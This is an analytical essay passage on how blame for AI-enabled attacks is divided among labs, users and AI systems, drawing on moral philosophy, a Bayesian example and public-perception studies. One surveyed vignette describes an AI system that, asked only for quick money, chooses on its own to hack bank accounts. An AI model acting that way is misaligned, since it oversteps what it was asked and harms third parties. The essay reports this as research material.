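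The labs deserve equal blame, which may be none, but the first should also investigate the attack, help the hospital and explain what happened. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and would think less of him if he didn't. Similarly, people could reasonably object if the first lab treated the attack as no concern of its own, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

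Outsiders may also have a good reason to judge the first lab more harshly, because they seldom know how careful each lab was. Suppose half of all labs are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious attack with their model, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. After an attack, the probability that the lab was careless is

10% / (10% + 1%) = 91%

If there is no attack, the probability that the lab was careless falls only from 50% to about 48%. So a year without an attack is hardly any evidence that the lab was careful, even though an attack is strong evidence that it was careless. Once investigators have established that both labs took the same precautions, the attack gives them no further evidence about blame.

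### How people assign blame

Psychologists have found that people judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful acts. In a 1991 study, Mark Spranca and colleagues described a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish he knows the opponent is allergic to, or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Most participants thought the recommendation was worse, although his aim was the same. The public may therefore blame a lab less for an attack that a withheld model would have prevented than for an equally bad attack carried out with a model it released. That gives a lab worried about its reputation a reason to wait too long.

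Results also affect blame. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate more highly when the patient survived than when he died, even though the surgeon knew the same risks in both cases. A developer can't expect the public to ignore an attack just because releasing the model was reasonable at the time.

People can also blame a company less when it causes harm through somebody else. In a 2009 study by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, people read about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer medicine or sold the rights to a smaller firm that raised the price even more. Those who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it had sold the rights. This leniency disappeared when people compared the two versions side by side. A developer that reaches the public through other companies' products may escape blame in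 the same way.

Carro and Lagnado directly tested how people judge an AI developer. They asked people in the UK and the US to rate each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. In the misuse version, which 81 people judged, a user told an AI system to break into bank accounts. The developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors.

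| Party | Blame | Ability to foresee the harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 71.3 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 53.5 |

People blamed the developer almost as much as the criminal, and thought the developer was better able to foresee the attack. Including the developer didn't make people blame the user less. The user's score was 86.8 in an earlier version that left the developer out.

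In another version, the user asked only for quick money, the AI system chose to hack the banks, and the developer had not done enough testing. People judged the developer about as harshly as before. This suggests that a company does little to reduce its blame by avoiding tests so that it can claim ignorance, though the two versions differed in other ways. Carro and Lagnado didn't include a developer that had delayed its release or fixed what its tests had found, so we can't tell from their results how much such care would reduce blame.

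People also blame the AI system itself, which cannot apologise or pay compensation. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the US, who ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. Reading about AI in human-like language made no substantial difference to their rankings, so such language may not be why people blame the system.

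*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 29.5% of survey participants wanted several parties to manage the risks of generative AI together, while 11.6% thought users should manage some of them. Participants often considered AI companies the most responsible, because "they built it".

Blaming the AI system can leave victims worse off. Nguyen and colleagues had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of unintended harm involving AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked the participants to divide all the fault among the victim, the user and the deployer.

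One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. With the AI system excluded, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. The deployer's share fell, even though it had put the system into use. If the loss were $100,000 and the victim's compensation were reduced in proportion to his share of the fault, he would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000.

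In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, some of the system's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. That figure assumes that the deployer ought to absorb the whole share. If it should instead be divided in proportion to everyone's original fault, the victim or the user still received too much in 27% of the judgements. These cases involved accidents, so a criminal user would probably receive far more of the blame. But a victim who had ignored a security warning might still be given some of the AI system's share.
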